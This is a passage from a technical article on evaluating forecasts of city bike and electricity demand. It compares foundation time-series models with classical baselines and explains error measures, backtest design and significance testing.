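The published results don't yet come from that process. The developers ran a backtest over 2025 to fill the platform, which is why the conference abstract of *TS-Arena* refers to "simulating" a year. Each foundation model joined only from its release date, so pretraining leakage is still unlikely. But Chronos-2, released in October, took part in only about a fifth of the year's hourly rounds for Germany, so its average isn't comparable to a full-year average for seasonal naive.

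Chronos-Bolt, released in November 2024, allows a cleaner comparison because it took part in nearly all the rounds:

| Electricity consumption | Seasonal naive MASE | Chronos-Bolt (base) MASE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, one day in quarter-hours | 0.643 | 0.259 | −60% |
| Germany, three days in hours | 0.669 | 0.243 | −64% |
| American grids, one day in quarter-hours | 0.606 | 0.482 | −20% |
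| American grids, three days in hours | 0.745 | 0.598 | −20% |

These are large gains over a whole year that the model had not seen, but the baselines are the weak point. TS-Arena's *Models* page lists only the last value, seasonal naive, a moving average and a seasonal average, so there is no comparison with ARIMA. If seasonal naive repeats the previous day here, a weekly version might narrow the German gap considerably.

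*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a live benchmark that includes ARIMA and scores each model only on data released after the model joined the benchmark. One of its 17 public datasets is the number of bikes available at New York's Citi Bike stations. The first results cover June 2026 and the ten datasets without gaps. With large errors weighted more heavily, the average ranks among twelve methods were 3.3 for TimesFM-2.5, 3.8 for Chronos-2, 7.5 for ARIMA and 9.0 for seasonal naive.

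Wen and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that foundation models consistently beat the classical methods. Toto, a foundation model from Datadog, ranked behind ARIMA on that measure, at 10.7. TimesFM-2.5 also ranked behind ARIMA on a score for the whole forecast distribution, at 9.2 against 8.7.

They also report that the live ranking of the foundation models nearly reverses the ranking on static benchmarks, with Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 near the bottom for probabilistic forecasts, and they attribute this to changes in the data over time. That explanation is doubtful, because in the following weeks the same two models were among those taking turns in first place on the same score. The cause may be technical, since the benchmark treats a forecast without quantiles as if it were completely certain, which would penalise any model whose quantiles failed to reach the scorer.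 Until the live results settle, they are better evidence on point forecasts than on forecast intervals.

Another live benchmark, *Impermanent* (2026), uses only activity on the software platform GitHub, so it has no direct bearing on city demand.

### What later data cannot rule out

Even a forecast recorded before the outcome is known may benefit from the model's familiarity with the type of data. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found the largest gains on Wikipedia page views, where the best foundation model's error was 17% to 28% below that of the best classical method. Page views also make up most of the real data used to train TimesFM. To check for a connection, they ranked the six foundation models on each series. The TimesFM models were ahead of the Chronos models by 0.53 places on Wikipedia but by only 0.09 elsewhere. The difference is small and comes from a single kind of data, and Moghadasi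 and Ghaderi present it as an association. It still fits the idea that a model does better on the kinds of series it was trained on, even for dates it has never seen.

Whether this is unfair depends on who wants the forecast. If a model has learned New York's demand patterns from public bike data, that knowledge will still be useful in New York next month, and an operator there can count it as real skill. An operator in a city that has never published its data should expect less accuracy. Live benchmarks are of limited help to that operator because they need promptly published public series, which are the most likely to end up in training data.

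Test data that current models haven't seen can also end up in the training data of later ones. TS-Arena releases its archive every quarter so that others can test new models offline, but developers can also train on it. A result from 2025 remains valid for that year's models, but the next generation needs a new test period.

An operator can avoid most of these problems by running a small live test. Each evening, a program stores the next week's forecasts from the foundation model, a well-built ARIMA and the weekly seasonal naive method, with a timestamp, and scores them when the counts come in. The data are new, they come from the right city, and nobody can adjust the settings afterwards. The main drawback is that the test takes a long time, because results from October alone do not show how well the methods forecast summer demand.

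## Choosing error measures and averaging across series

To compare methods using a log of stored forecasts, the tester has to choose an error measure and a way of averaging over stations. Either choice can change which method does better on the same log, even when the tester is choosing between two common error measures.

### Absolute and squared errors

Let $y_t$ be the demand in hour $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ the forecast and $n$ the number of forecasts. The mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE) are

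$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|y_t-\hat{y}_t| \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2}$$

Suppose a quiet station has 0, 0, 0 and 5 departures in four hours, and two methods each forecast the same number for every hour:

| Forecast | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 1.25 (the mean) | 1.88 | 2.17 |

Raising the forecast above 0 makes the error larger in three hours and smaller in one, so the MAE goes up. The MAE is lowest at the median, which has as many outcomes above it as below. The RMSE squares each error, which gives the single miss of 5 much more weight, and it is lowest at the mean. Gneiting (2009) warns in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that using a measure that doesn't match the kind of forecast requested can lead to badly wrong conclusions.

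Foundation models' point forecasts are usually medians, which suit the MAE, whereas the historical average and ARIMA forecast means, which suit the RMSE. At quiet stations, the MAE therefore favours the foundation model and the RMSE favours the older methods, even if both predict the distribution of demand equally well. In simulated demand with about 70% zeros, Ebrahim and colleagues found that TimesFM-3 beat AutoARIMA on absolute errors but lost on squared ones, and that forecasting zero every time did even better on absolute errors. An ARIMA fitted to logarithms is an exception because converting its forecast back to trips makes it suited to absolute error, as Davydenko and Fildes (2016) explain in *Forecast Error Measures*.

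The solution is to use every method's median forecast for the MAE and its mean forecast for the RMSE. For the MAE, the tester can replace the four-week mean with a median over past weeks. For the RMSE, the tester can average a foundation model's quantiles to approximate its mean. This averaging made TimesFM-3 about as accurate on squared errors as the best methods designed for sparse demand. The approximation is rough where demand is low. If departures occur at random at an average rate of 0.5 an hour, the nine correct quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 are six zeros and three ones, which average 0.33 rather than 0.5.

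The mismatch matters less when demand is spread evenly around its mean, as it often is for a whole city's electricity use. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, cite a study in which the same methods came out best on a wide range of measures when the sample was large. They also consider it useful to evaluate one set of forecasts on several measures if the application needs forecasts that do reasonably well on all of them.

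### Percentage errors and zeros

The mean absolute percentage error divides each error by the demand in that hour:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|y_t-\hat{y}_t|}{y_t}$$

Percentage error is undefined when demand is zero, as it was in 41% of station-hours in Shanghai. *Scaling-aware rating of Poisson-limited demand forecasts* (2022) notes that the result then depends heavily on how the tester treats the zeros. Software often drops those hours. In the example above, this leaves only the hour with 5 departures, so a method that forecasts 5 every hour gets a perfect score even though it predicts 20 departures in total and only 5 occurred.

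MAPE also favours forecasts that are too low. Davydenko and Fildes give the example of demand spread evenly between 10 and 50. The mean and median are both 30, but a forecast of 22 has a MAPE of about 38%, against 44% for a forecast of 30. An operator who chose methods by MAPE would tend to run short of bikes. The measure gives little weight to peaks, because an error of 40 trips out of 400 at 8 am counts as much as an error of one out of 10 at night.

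For a city's total electricity demand, which never comes near zero, MAPE is easy to understand and causes few problems. For bike stations, the weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) is a better percentage measure. It is the sum of all absolute errors divided by the sum of demand. This equals the MAE divided by mean demand, so WAPE, like the MAE, favors forecasts of the median.

### Scaled errors

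MASE divides the MAE by the seasonal naive method's mean error in the past data. With $T$ past values and a season of $m$ hours,

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE in the test}}{\dfrac{1}{T-m}\displaystyle\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}$$

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) as a standard measure because it still works when demand contains zeros. Their original version divided the forecast's error by that of the last-value forecast. A squared version, the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), suits series with many zeros. The M5 forecasting competition required the RMSSE because, as *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* (2022) explains, a flat forecast of zero often scores best under absolute error.

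A MASE below 1 doesn't mean that a method beat seasonal naive in the test, because MASE divides the method's error by seasonal naive's error in an earlier period. Seasonal naive scored 1.443 in the Danish test over New Year and 0.643 on Germany's quarter-hourly electricity use in TS-Arena. Readers need seasonal naive's MASE in the same test to judge the other methods.

MASE also depends on the seasonal period. Suppose demand at a station typically differs by 30 trips from the hour before, by 25 from the day before and by 15 from the week before. A mean error of 12 trips then gives a MASE of 0.40 with an hourly period, 0.48 with a daily period and 0.80 with a weekly period. MASE values from papers that use different periods are therefore not comparable. Shchur and colleagues point out that an update to pandas, a common Python library, can change the detected data frequency and therefore the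 period, which can happen without anyone noticing.

A short history makes the denominator unstable. In Ebrahim and colleagues' simulations of one type of monthly series, the denominator's standard deviation across series was 33% of its mean with 24 past values but only 9% with 200. With two weeks of hourly bike data and a weekly period, the denominator comes only from comparing the second week with the first. If one of those weeks was rainy, the denominator is too large and every method looks good.

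All methods share the same denominator at a given station, so it affects how much the station counts in the average but not how the methods rank there. Suppose one of 20 stations was closed for most of the training period and had a seasonal naive error of only 0.05 trips an hour. If a method's error there is 1 trip an hour after the station reopens, its MASE is 20. With a MASE of 0.8 at the other 19 stations, the method averages 1.76, more than half of it from that one station. A tester can avoid this by dividing by the baseline's error in the test period instead, or by setting a minimum denominator in advance and reporting how many stations it affects.

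### Quantile loss, coverage and width

Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, scores a forecast $\hat{y}^{(q)}$ of the quantile $q$:

$$\rho_q = \begin{cases} q\,(y-\hat{y}^{(q)}) & \text{if } y \ge \hat{y}^{(q)} \\ (1-q)\,(\hat{y}^{(q)}-y) & \text{if } y < \hat{y}^{(q)}\end{cases}$$

If the 0.9 quantile forecast is 12 bikes, the quantile loss is $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$ when demand is 15 and $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$ when demand is 9. The loss per bike is nine times as large when the forecast is too low as when it is too high, so the best forecast is one that demand exceeds only one time in ten. At $q = 0.5$ the loss is half the absolute error. Shchur and colleagues double the loss to remove the factor of one half, but Ebrahim and colleagues do not, so their raw scores are not comparable.

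Averaging the loss over many quantiles scores the whole forecast distribution. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the average to every quantile level between 0 and 1. The CRPS of a point forecast equals its absolute error, so a method that supplies only point forecasts is at a disadvantage against any method with sensible quantiles.

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall between the lower and upper ends of an interval, $l_t$ and $u_t$:

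$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{l_t \le y_t \le u_t\}$$

An 80% interval should cover about 80% of outcomes. At quiet stations a correct interval can cover more, because demand comes in whole numbers. If departures are random and average 0.5 an hour, the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles are 0 and 1, so the interval covers 91% of hours.

Average coverage can look accurate even when intervals are much too narrow or too wide in individual cases. In Ebrahim and colleagues' simulations, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals contained between 80% and 83% of outcomes on average at every series length, but between 58% and 92% in individual scenarios. Testers of city demand forecasts should therefore report coverage separately for peak hours, nights and holidays.

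Coverage also doesn't measure usefulness, since an interval from zero to a million trips covers every outcome. The interval score accounts for both width and misses. For an 80% interval, it is the width plus 10 times how far the outcome falls outside the interval. Suppose one method always gives 300 to 500 trips and covers all ten outcomes, while another always gives 350 to 450 and misses two of them by 6 trips each. The first method's average score is 200 and the second's is $100 + 10 \times 12/10 = 112$. A lower score is better, so the narrower intervals are preferable, and they also have the correct coverage of 80%.

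### Busy stations, quiet stations and the city total

The simplest way to average over stations is to pool all the errors, but then the busiest stations dominate, especially in the RMSE. Here is an invented network with one busy station and nine quiet ones, where each method's errors at a station are all the same size:

| | Error at the busy station | Error at each quiet station | Pooled MAE | Pooled RMSE |
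|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | 20 | 0.5 | 2.45 | 6.34 |
| Baseline | 18 | 1.0 | 2.70 | 5.77 |

The foundation model halves the error at nine out of ten stations but still has the worse pooled RMSE, because the busy station contributes 99% of the model's squared error. The same problem affected the M-Competition, an early forecasting contest. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, report a re-examination which found that five of the contest's 1,001 series dominated the RMSE rankings.

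Averaging scaled errors gives every station the same weight. In the invented network, the foundation model's error averages 56% of the baseline's. Equal weights suit a claim about how well a model forecasts stations in general, but they make a station with one departure every three hours count as much as the one outside the main railway station. If each wrongly forecast trip costs the operator the same amount at every station, the pooled MAE is the better guide.

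A model can also be more accurate than another at most stations but less accurate for the city total. Suppose one method misses by 3 trips at each of 342 stations, too high or too low at random, while another is always 2 trips too low. The second is more accurate at every station. In the city total, the first method's errors mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 55 trips, while the second's add up to 684. Testers should therefore report the error of the total and the mean error with its sign, which reveals a consistent bias.

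Adding up median forecasts produces such a bias. If each of the 342 stations averages half a departure an hour, every median is 0 and so is their sum, but the expected total is 171. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives a milder example with two skewed series. The forecast with the lowest MAE is 1.678 for each series, which makes a sum of 3.356, but the forecast with the lowest MAE for their total is 3.672 if the series are independent. The mean of a total always equals the sum of the means, so the commentary recommends squared error for forecasts that have to be consistent across levels. A tester who needs only the total can have the model forecast it directly.

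### Skill scores and geometric means

A skill score expresses an error relative to a baseline:

$$S = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The skill score is a model's improvement over the baseline divided by the improvement a perfect forecast would make (Wheatcroft, 2019, *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*). A score of 0.3 means the model's error is 30% lower than the baseline's, and a negative score means the model did worse than the baseline.

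Averaging over datasets needs care because the errors are ratios. Suppose a model has half the baseline's error in one city and twice its error in another. The ratios 0.5 and 2 have an ordinary average of 1.25, so the model looks 25% worse. But with the roles reversed the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and the baseline looks 25% worse than the model. Davydenko and Fildes criticise the usual way of averaging MASE for this reason, since it overrates the benchmark. The geometric mean multiplies the ratios and takes the root, here $\sqrt{0.5 \times 2} = 1$, which is the same in both directions. For $R$ datasets, the skill score becomes

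$$S = 1 - \left(\prod_{r=1}^{R}\frac{E_{r,\text{model}}}{E_{r,\text{baseline}}}\right)^{1/R}$$

The choice of average can reverse a finding. Davydenko and Fildes studied 412 series of product sales for which experts had adjusted computer forecasts by hand. The adjustments raised the MAPE from 48% to 57%, largely because of extreme percentage errors in months with low sales. But the geometric mean of the relative MAEs showed a 10% improvement.

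Geometric means can also mislead, because one near-perfect result can outweigh many poor ones. If a model's error is 20% above the baseline's in nine cities and 99% below it in a tenth, its skill score is still 26%. Shchur and colleagues limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100, which would not change this example. They also report how often each model wins, which would reveal the nine losses. A geometric mean doesn't measure total savings either, so an operator who wants that figure should add up each method's errors or costs across all locations before dividing.

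Skill scores also depend on the error measure. In *GIFT-Eval*, Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) found that AutoARIMA's MAPE on transport data was 7% higher than seasonal naive's, but its CRPS was 21% lower. This can happen because CRPS also scores the prediction intervals, and seasonal naive's intervals may have been poor. A large gain in CRPS is therefore weak evidence of better point forecasts.

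### Failed runs

When a method crashes or runs out of time, fev-bench substitutes seasonal naive's score. That is a ratio of 1, so it pulls the skill score towards zero. If $F$ of $R$ tasks failed and $S$ is the published score, the score on the remaining tasks is

$$S' = 1 - (1-S)^{R/(R-F)}$$

When a model fails on a task, fev-bench uses seasonal naive's score instead. The statistical ensemble failed on 11 of the 100 tasks, and leaving these out raises its skill score on quantile loss from 20.2% to 22.4%, still less than half of Chronos-2's 47.3%. In a test on ten cities, an ARIMA that fails in three and reduces the error by 30% in the other seven would get a skill score of 22% under this rule. If its error were instead 30% higher than seasonal naive's in those seven cities, it would appear only 20% worse.

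Leaving out failed tasks can mislead too, because methods tend to fail on long or unusual series where they might also have forecast badly. The R-universe release notes for scoringutils, an R package for scoring forecasts, list other options, such as keeping only the cases that all methods completed or filling gaps with the worst score. Substituting the seasonal naive forecast is realistic for an operator, since last week's figures are an obvious backup when a program crashes. A paper should report the score with these substitutions alongside the score on the tasks that every method completed.

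### Starting from the decision

The best measure is the one closest to what a forecast error costs. If each missing bike costs an operator €4 in lost revenue and goodwill, and each surplus bike costs €1 to move, the total cost is five times the quantile loss at $q = 4/(4+1) = 0.8$. The operator should therefore stock the 0.8 quantile and compare methods by their loss at that level. The MAE is less suitable here because it weights a missing bike and a surplus bike equally.

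The forecast must also cover the right period. A crew that visits once a day needs to know how far departures will exceed arrivals before the next visit. Adding up the hourly 0.8 quantiles usually gives too high a figure, since demand is rarely high in every hour. The tester should instead forecast the running total and score that forecast.

| Decision | Quantity to forecast | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
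| Restocking a bike station | Largest net outflow before the next visit | Quantile loss at the level set by the costs |
| Planning the size of the fleet | City-wide trips in the busiest hours | RMSE of the total, with the mean error |
| Buying power a day ahead | Hourly demand of all customers together | MAE if shortages and surpluses cost the same, otherwise quantile loss |
| Protecting a transformer that feeds chargers | Daily peak load | Quantile loss at 0.95 or higher, with coverage on peak days |

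If the cost of a power shortage rises steeply with its size, squared error is a better approximation than absolute error.

Even a suitable error measure only approximates what forecast errors cost the operator. Hewamalage and colleagues cite a study of the M5 sales data in which simple methods could outperform sophisticated machine learning when judged by the resulting inventory. An operator can check whether the same happens with its own data by replaying past weeks with each method's forecasts, applying the usual restocking or purchasing rules, and comparing the lost trips, van journeys or power bills.

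## Choosing test periods and telling a real difference from chance

Testing the methods on past weeks shows an operator which one did better in those weeks, but the result may not hold next month. A method that came out 3% ahead may simply have suited the weather. To judge whether its lead is likely to last, the operator needs to know which days the test covered and how much the gap between the methods varied from day to day.

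### Setting up a rolling-origin backtest

For hourly demand, a backtest takes five steps:

1. Divide the data by date. The test period comes last, and a validation period for choosing settings comes before it. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* uses 359 days for the test and the 180 days before them for tuning.
2. Choose the longest horizon, for example 168 hours.
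3. Place the forecast origins. The first is at the start of the test period and the last is one full horizon before its end. The step between them is usually an hour, a day or a week.
4. At each origin, give every method the data up to that moment, refit the statistical models if a refit is due, and store the forecasts for all 168 hours.
5. Average the errors separately for each horizon, or for narrow bands such as one to three hours.

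Meyer and colleagues, who traced the datasets behind 22 foundation models, note that developers typically test on many series but split each one into past and future only once. Such a test shows whether a model can handle different kinds of series, but it covers only one test period per series.

All methods should be tested from the same forecast origins, or one method's average may leave out the hardest days. The code for the household study checks that all methods cover the same houses, origins and days before it computes any score. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) recommends reporting which origins the tester excluded.

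The origins should also be the same for every horizon. Near the end of the data, some origins have an outcome for the one-day forecast but not for the seven-day forecast. If the tester keeps those extra one-day forecasts, a difference in accuracy between the horizons may come from the extra days. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (2026) avoids this by using only origins that have outcomes at all 14 of its daily horizons.

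A small step between forecast origins produces many origins but not much more information. ChandraMohan's 840 hourly origins span only 35 days. Week-ahead forecasts made at 6 pm and 7 pm on the same day share 167 of their 168 target hours.

Some steps also tie each horizon to a fixed time of day. If every forecast starts at midnight, "three hours ahead" always means the quiet hour before 3 am, and "eight hours ahead" always includes the morning rush. The error will then seem to grow with the horizon even if forecasting further ahead is no harder. In the household study, all 48 origins fall on a Sunday, so its one-day-ahead scores describe only Mondays. An operator who always forecasts at 6 pm should test at 6 pm and accept that each horizon is tied to one time of day. For a general claim about horizons, a step of 25 hours works better, because the forecasts then start at every hour of the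 week over 25 weeks.

### What "short", "medium" and "long" mean

GIFT-Eval defines its horizons in time steps instead of hours. Aksu and colleagues use 48 steps as the short horizon for hourly data and for most data recorded more often, and multiply it by 10 for medium and by 15 for long. The same label therefore covers very different lengths of time:

| Interval between values | Short | Medium | Long |
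|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4 hours | 40 hours | 2.5 days |
| 10 minutes | 8 hours | 3.3 days | 5 days |
| 15 minutes | 12 hours | 5 days | 7.5 days |
| 1 hour | 2 days | 20 days | 30 days |

For most daily series the horizon is 30 days, which GIFT-Eval counts as short. A finding that a model "does worse at long horizons" could therefore refer to the day after tomorrow or to next month. Other studies divide horizons differently. For example, the household study reports results for the next day, the next 7 days and the next 30 days. For city demand, giving the horizon in hours or days, without labels, is clearest.

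GIFT-Eval tests on the last 10% of each series and moves the origin forward by a full horizon each time, so the forecast windows do not overlap. For a calendar year of hourly data, the test begins on 25 November. This period fits 18 short forecasts but only one complete long one, which runs through Christmas. The long-horizon score for such a dataset therefore depends on a single month, however many sensors it contains.

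### What a ten-day test misses

Short test periods are common in studies of city demand. Graser's bike backtest, for example, covers ten days. Ten consecutive days contain two to four weekend days, so weekends make up 20% to 40% of the test, compared with 29% of the year. Each day of the week occurs only once or twice.

A test in May cannot show how well a method forecasts demand when roads are icy or the university term is starting. It probably won't include a transport strike either. An event that happens on two days a year has about a 5% chance of falling within a given ten-day period.

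These gaps can bias a comparison because methods differ most on unusual days. In Kreusel and colleagues' tests, for example, a holiday calendar made a large difference to the errors on holidays. In an invented example, a model's error is 5% below the baseline's on ordinary days and 40% below it on holidays. If the baseline's error is about the same on both kinds of day, and a year has 11 holidays, the model's gain over the year is 6%. The gain is 15.5% in a ten-day test around Christmas with three holidays, and 5% in a ten-day test in October with none. All three figures are correct for their own period, but only the first is the gain the operator can expect over a year.

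An operator learns more from the same number of test days by spreading them out. *Wind Speed Forecasting Using a Spatio-Temporal Hybrid Model* (2026) uses five ten-day tests spread over 1,818 days. The tests start 427 days apart, so each falls about two months later in the year than the one before. A bike-sharing operator with a year of data could test one week in each month, which gives 84 test days and covers every season.

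Short tests are also a poor guide to which settings will work best next time. *A Verifier from the Past* (2026) ranked different versions of the input to Chronos-2 by their error in a backtest, and then by their error on the values that followed. Over 93 GIFT-Eval configurations, the median correlation between the two rankings was 0.63 when errors were averaged over many windows, but 0.25 for single windows. Entire models may differ more than versions of one model's input, and so would be easier to rank, but one window is still weak evidence.

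### Why many stations do not replace many days

A test on 342 stations for ten days gives 3,420 daily results per method, but these results are not independent, because a model that handles rain badly will do badly at most stations on the same wet day.

Suppose a model's daily gain over the baseline at one station has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the gains at any two stations on the same day have a correlation of $\rho$. The standard deviation of the average over $N$ stations is

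$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}}$$

With $\sigma = 30\%$, $N = 342$ and no correlation, this is 1.6%. With a correlation of 0.1, it is 9.6%, about the same as for ten independent stations, and adding another thousand stations would barely reduce it.

A tester who ignores the correlation would calculate a standard error of $30/\sqrt{3420} = 0.5\%$ for the ten-day average. A 3% gain would then be almost six standard errors from zero, which looks like overwhelming evidence. The correct standard error is about 3%, even if the days are independent, so the gain is about one standard error from zero.

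The remedy is to combine the errors from all stations into one figure per day and treat the days as the sample. The two methods should also be compared day by day, by subtracting one's error from the other's. Both usually make larger errors on difficult days, and the subtraction removes much of that shared variation. Separate error bars for each method's average would still include that variation and could hide a consistent gain.

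### How many days a test needs

In an invented network, the daily gain averages 3% with a standard deviation of 10%. After ten days, the standard error of the average gain is $10/\sqrt{10} = 3.2\%$. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −4% to +10%, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate loss to a substantial gain.

Testers usually call a result significant at the 5% level if a gap of that size would arise less than 5% of the time between equally accurate methods. Power is the chance of getting a significant result when a real difference exists. In the invented network, a ten-day test has a power of only about 14%, so it would miss the real 3% gain six times out of seven. For a power of 80%, the number of independent days needed is

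$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\times 10}{3}\right)^2 \approx 87$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

A ten-day test can also make the gain look larger than it is. With a standard error of 3.2%, an observed gain is significant only if it is above about 7%, so any significant gain will be more than twice the true gain of 3%. If journals mostly publish significant results, the average published gain from short tests will be too high.

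Days are rarely independent. A spell of hot weather lasts for several days, and a model that handles heat well will be ahead throughout. If the correlation between one day's gain and the next is $r$, and it fades at the same rate over longer gaps, the number of days needed grows by a factor of about $(1+r)/(1-r)$:

| True average gain | Independent days | $r = 0.3$ | $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
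| 1% | 785 | 1,458 | 2,355 |
| 2% | 196 | 364 | 589 |
| 3% | 87 | 162 | 262 |
| 5% | 31 | 58 | 94 |

With $r = 0.5$, the standard error after ten days rises from 3.2% to 5.1%. Spreading the test over the year also helps here, because weeks a month apart have less in common than consecutive weeks.

It is hard to make a test both long and free of leakage. If daily gains are independent and vary by 10%, the seven weeks of data available since Timestral's release are enough to detect a gain of 4% or more with 80% power. A tester could easily detect a model that cuts the error by a third, but could not reliably tell a good foundation model from a good ARIMA model if their errors differed by 2%.

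The standard deviation of 10% is an assumption, and the actual value varies between networks. An operator can estimate it from the daily gains over a few weeks of the validation period, and then work out how long the test has to be.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test for comparing two forecasts in 1995. It starts from the difference in loss at each time $t$,

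$$d_t = L(e_{1,t}) - L(e_{2,t})$$

where $e_{1,t}$ and $e_{2,t}$ are the two methods' errors and $L$ is the chosen loss, such as the absolute error. If the methods are equally accurate, $d_t$ averages zero in the long run. For $P$ differences with a mean of $\bar d$, the test statistic is

$$DM = \frac{\sqrt{P}\;\bar d}{\hat\sigma}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j$$

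Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, $\hat\gamma_j$ is the covariance between differences $j$ steps apart, and $h$ is the horizon in steps. A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The formula includes covariances because one unexpected event can affect the errors of several forecasts made more than one step ahead. For example, if an operator forecasts two days ahead, Monday's forecast for Wednesday and Tuesday's forecast for Thursday both miss a storm that nobody expected before Wednesday. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that the errors of an ideal forecast $h$ steps ahead are correlated over at most $h-1$ steps, so the formula includes covariances only up to that lag. For one step ahead, there are none. The statistic is then the mean divided by its ordinary standard error, which is about 0.95 for the invented network after ten days.

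Real forecasts are not ideal, so their errors can stay correlated for longer. The formula also estimates the covariances poorly from short samples, and it can even give a negative variance. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a correction for small samples in 1997. It multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{P+1-2h+h(h-1)/P}{P}}$$

and compares the result with a $t$ distribution with $P-1$ degrees of freedom, which has a higher threshold than 1.96.

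For example, suppose an operator forecasts daily totals seven days ahead and has 28 daily differences, and $DM$ is 2.3. This is significant under the original test. The correction factor is 0.77, which lowers the statistic to 1.77, below the threshold of 2.05. With 365 differences and the same $DM$, the factor would be 0.98 and the result would remain significant.

The correction is not always enough. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, a software package for these tests, simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasts and counted how often each test wrongly found a difference. A sound test at the 5% level should do so about 5% of the time:

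| Test | 1 step ahead, 75 observations | 12 steps ahead, 75 observations | 12 steps ahead, 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold–Mariano | 4.7% | 16.0% | 4.0% |
| Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold | 4.2% | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Fixed-b | 4.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| $t$-test on five block averages | 5.5% | 4.5% | 5.7% |

The fixed-b test includes covariances over a longer stretch and raises the threshold to allow for the error in estimating them. With 75 observations, the threshold is about 2.44 instead of 1.96. When Shin and Schor adjusted all the tests to the same rate of false alarms, the fixed-b test detected real differences at least as well as the original. They recommend reporting it, which is sensible for a few months of daily results.

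The conclusion can depend on the choice of test. Shin and Schor compared professional forecasters' estimates of American economic growth with a no-change forecast over 40 quarters. The difference in accuracy was significant under the original test, with a statistic of 2.79, but not under the fixed-b test, whose statistic of 2.26 fell below the threshold of about 2.6 for so few observations.

The simplest method, in the last row of the table, is to divide the test period into a few blocks, average the differences within each, and run an ordinary $t$-test on the averages. This needs no estimate of the covariances, but it wastes information. In simulations with 1,000 observations and a real difference, this method with five blocks detected the difference 57% of the time, compared with 81% for the fixed-b test.

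For city demand, the most common mistake is to enter too many numbers into the Diebold–Mariano test. Day-ahead forecasts for ten days give 240 hourly differences per station, or 82,080 across 342 stations. Entering them as separate one-step results makes almost any gap look significant. Averaging over stations and hours first leaves ten differences, one per day. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) points out that the test relies on a large-sample approximation, so the test period should be as long as possible. Ten days are too few. Ebrahim and colleagues dropped the test from their plan because their real data gave them only three forecast origins per series.

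The test also assumes that the differences behave the same way throughout the period and that the correlation between them fades quickly, as *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) explains. A lockdown or a month-long strike breaks the first condition. According to *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification* (2021), shifts and outliers in the test period also reduce the power of the usual versions of the test. One extreme day can inflate the estimated variance so much that a consistent gain on all other days is no longer significant. In such cases, plotting the daily differences and reporting the unusual days separately is better than relying on one statistic.

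### Resampling whole weeks

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed data. It suits skill scores and other ratios, for which the Diebold–Mariano formula is less convenient. For city demand, each draw should be a whole day or week with all its stations and hours. This preserves the correlation between stations on the same day and, with weekly blocks, between neighbouring days.

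Here are two methods' total absolute errors over six weeks in an invented network, in thousands of trips:

| Week | Foundation model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 100 |
| 2 | 102 | 104 |
| 3 | 88 | 96 |
| 4 | 110 | 108 |
| 5 | 97 | 103 |
| 6 | 120 | 119 |
| Total | 612 | 630 |

The model's error is 2.9% lower. To see how far this depends on the particular weeks, the tester does the following:

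1. Draw six weeks at random, allowing repeats. One draw might be weeks 2, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 6.
2. Add up both methods' errors for the drawn weeks. Here they are 651 and 657.
3. Compute the gain, which is now 0.9%.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gains.

For these six weeks, the bootstrap interval runs from roughly 0% to 6%, which is too narrow because a bootstrap with so few blocks understates the uncertainty. A $t$-interval from the same weeks runs from about −1% to 7%. With 20 or more weeks, the two intervals would be nearly the same.

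Blocks should be clearly longer than the forecast horizon. A week-ahead forecast made on Friday mostly covers the following week, so its error depends on events in two neighbouring weeks. For week-ahead forecasts, blocks of two to four weeks are safer, but they require a longer test period. However the blocks are chosen, they include only conditions that occurred during the test.

Some testers resample stations instead of weeks. This tests whether the result would hold at other stations in the same network on the same days, so it can produce a very narrow interval around a gain that came from one lucky week.

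### Many comparisons at once

A study that compares a model with a baseline at five horizons in four cities runs 20 tests. If the methods were equally accurate everywhere and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$, so reporting only the significant results would be misleading.

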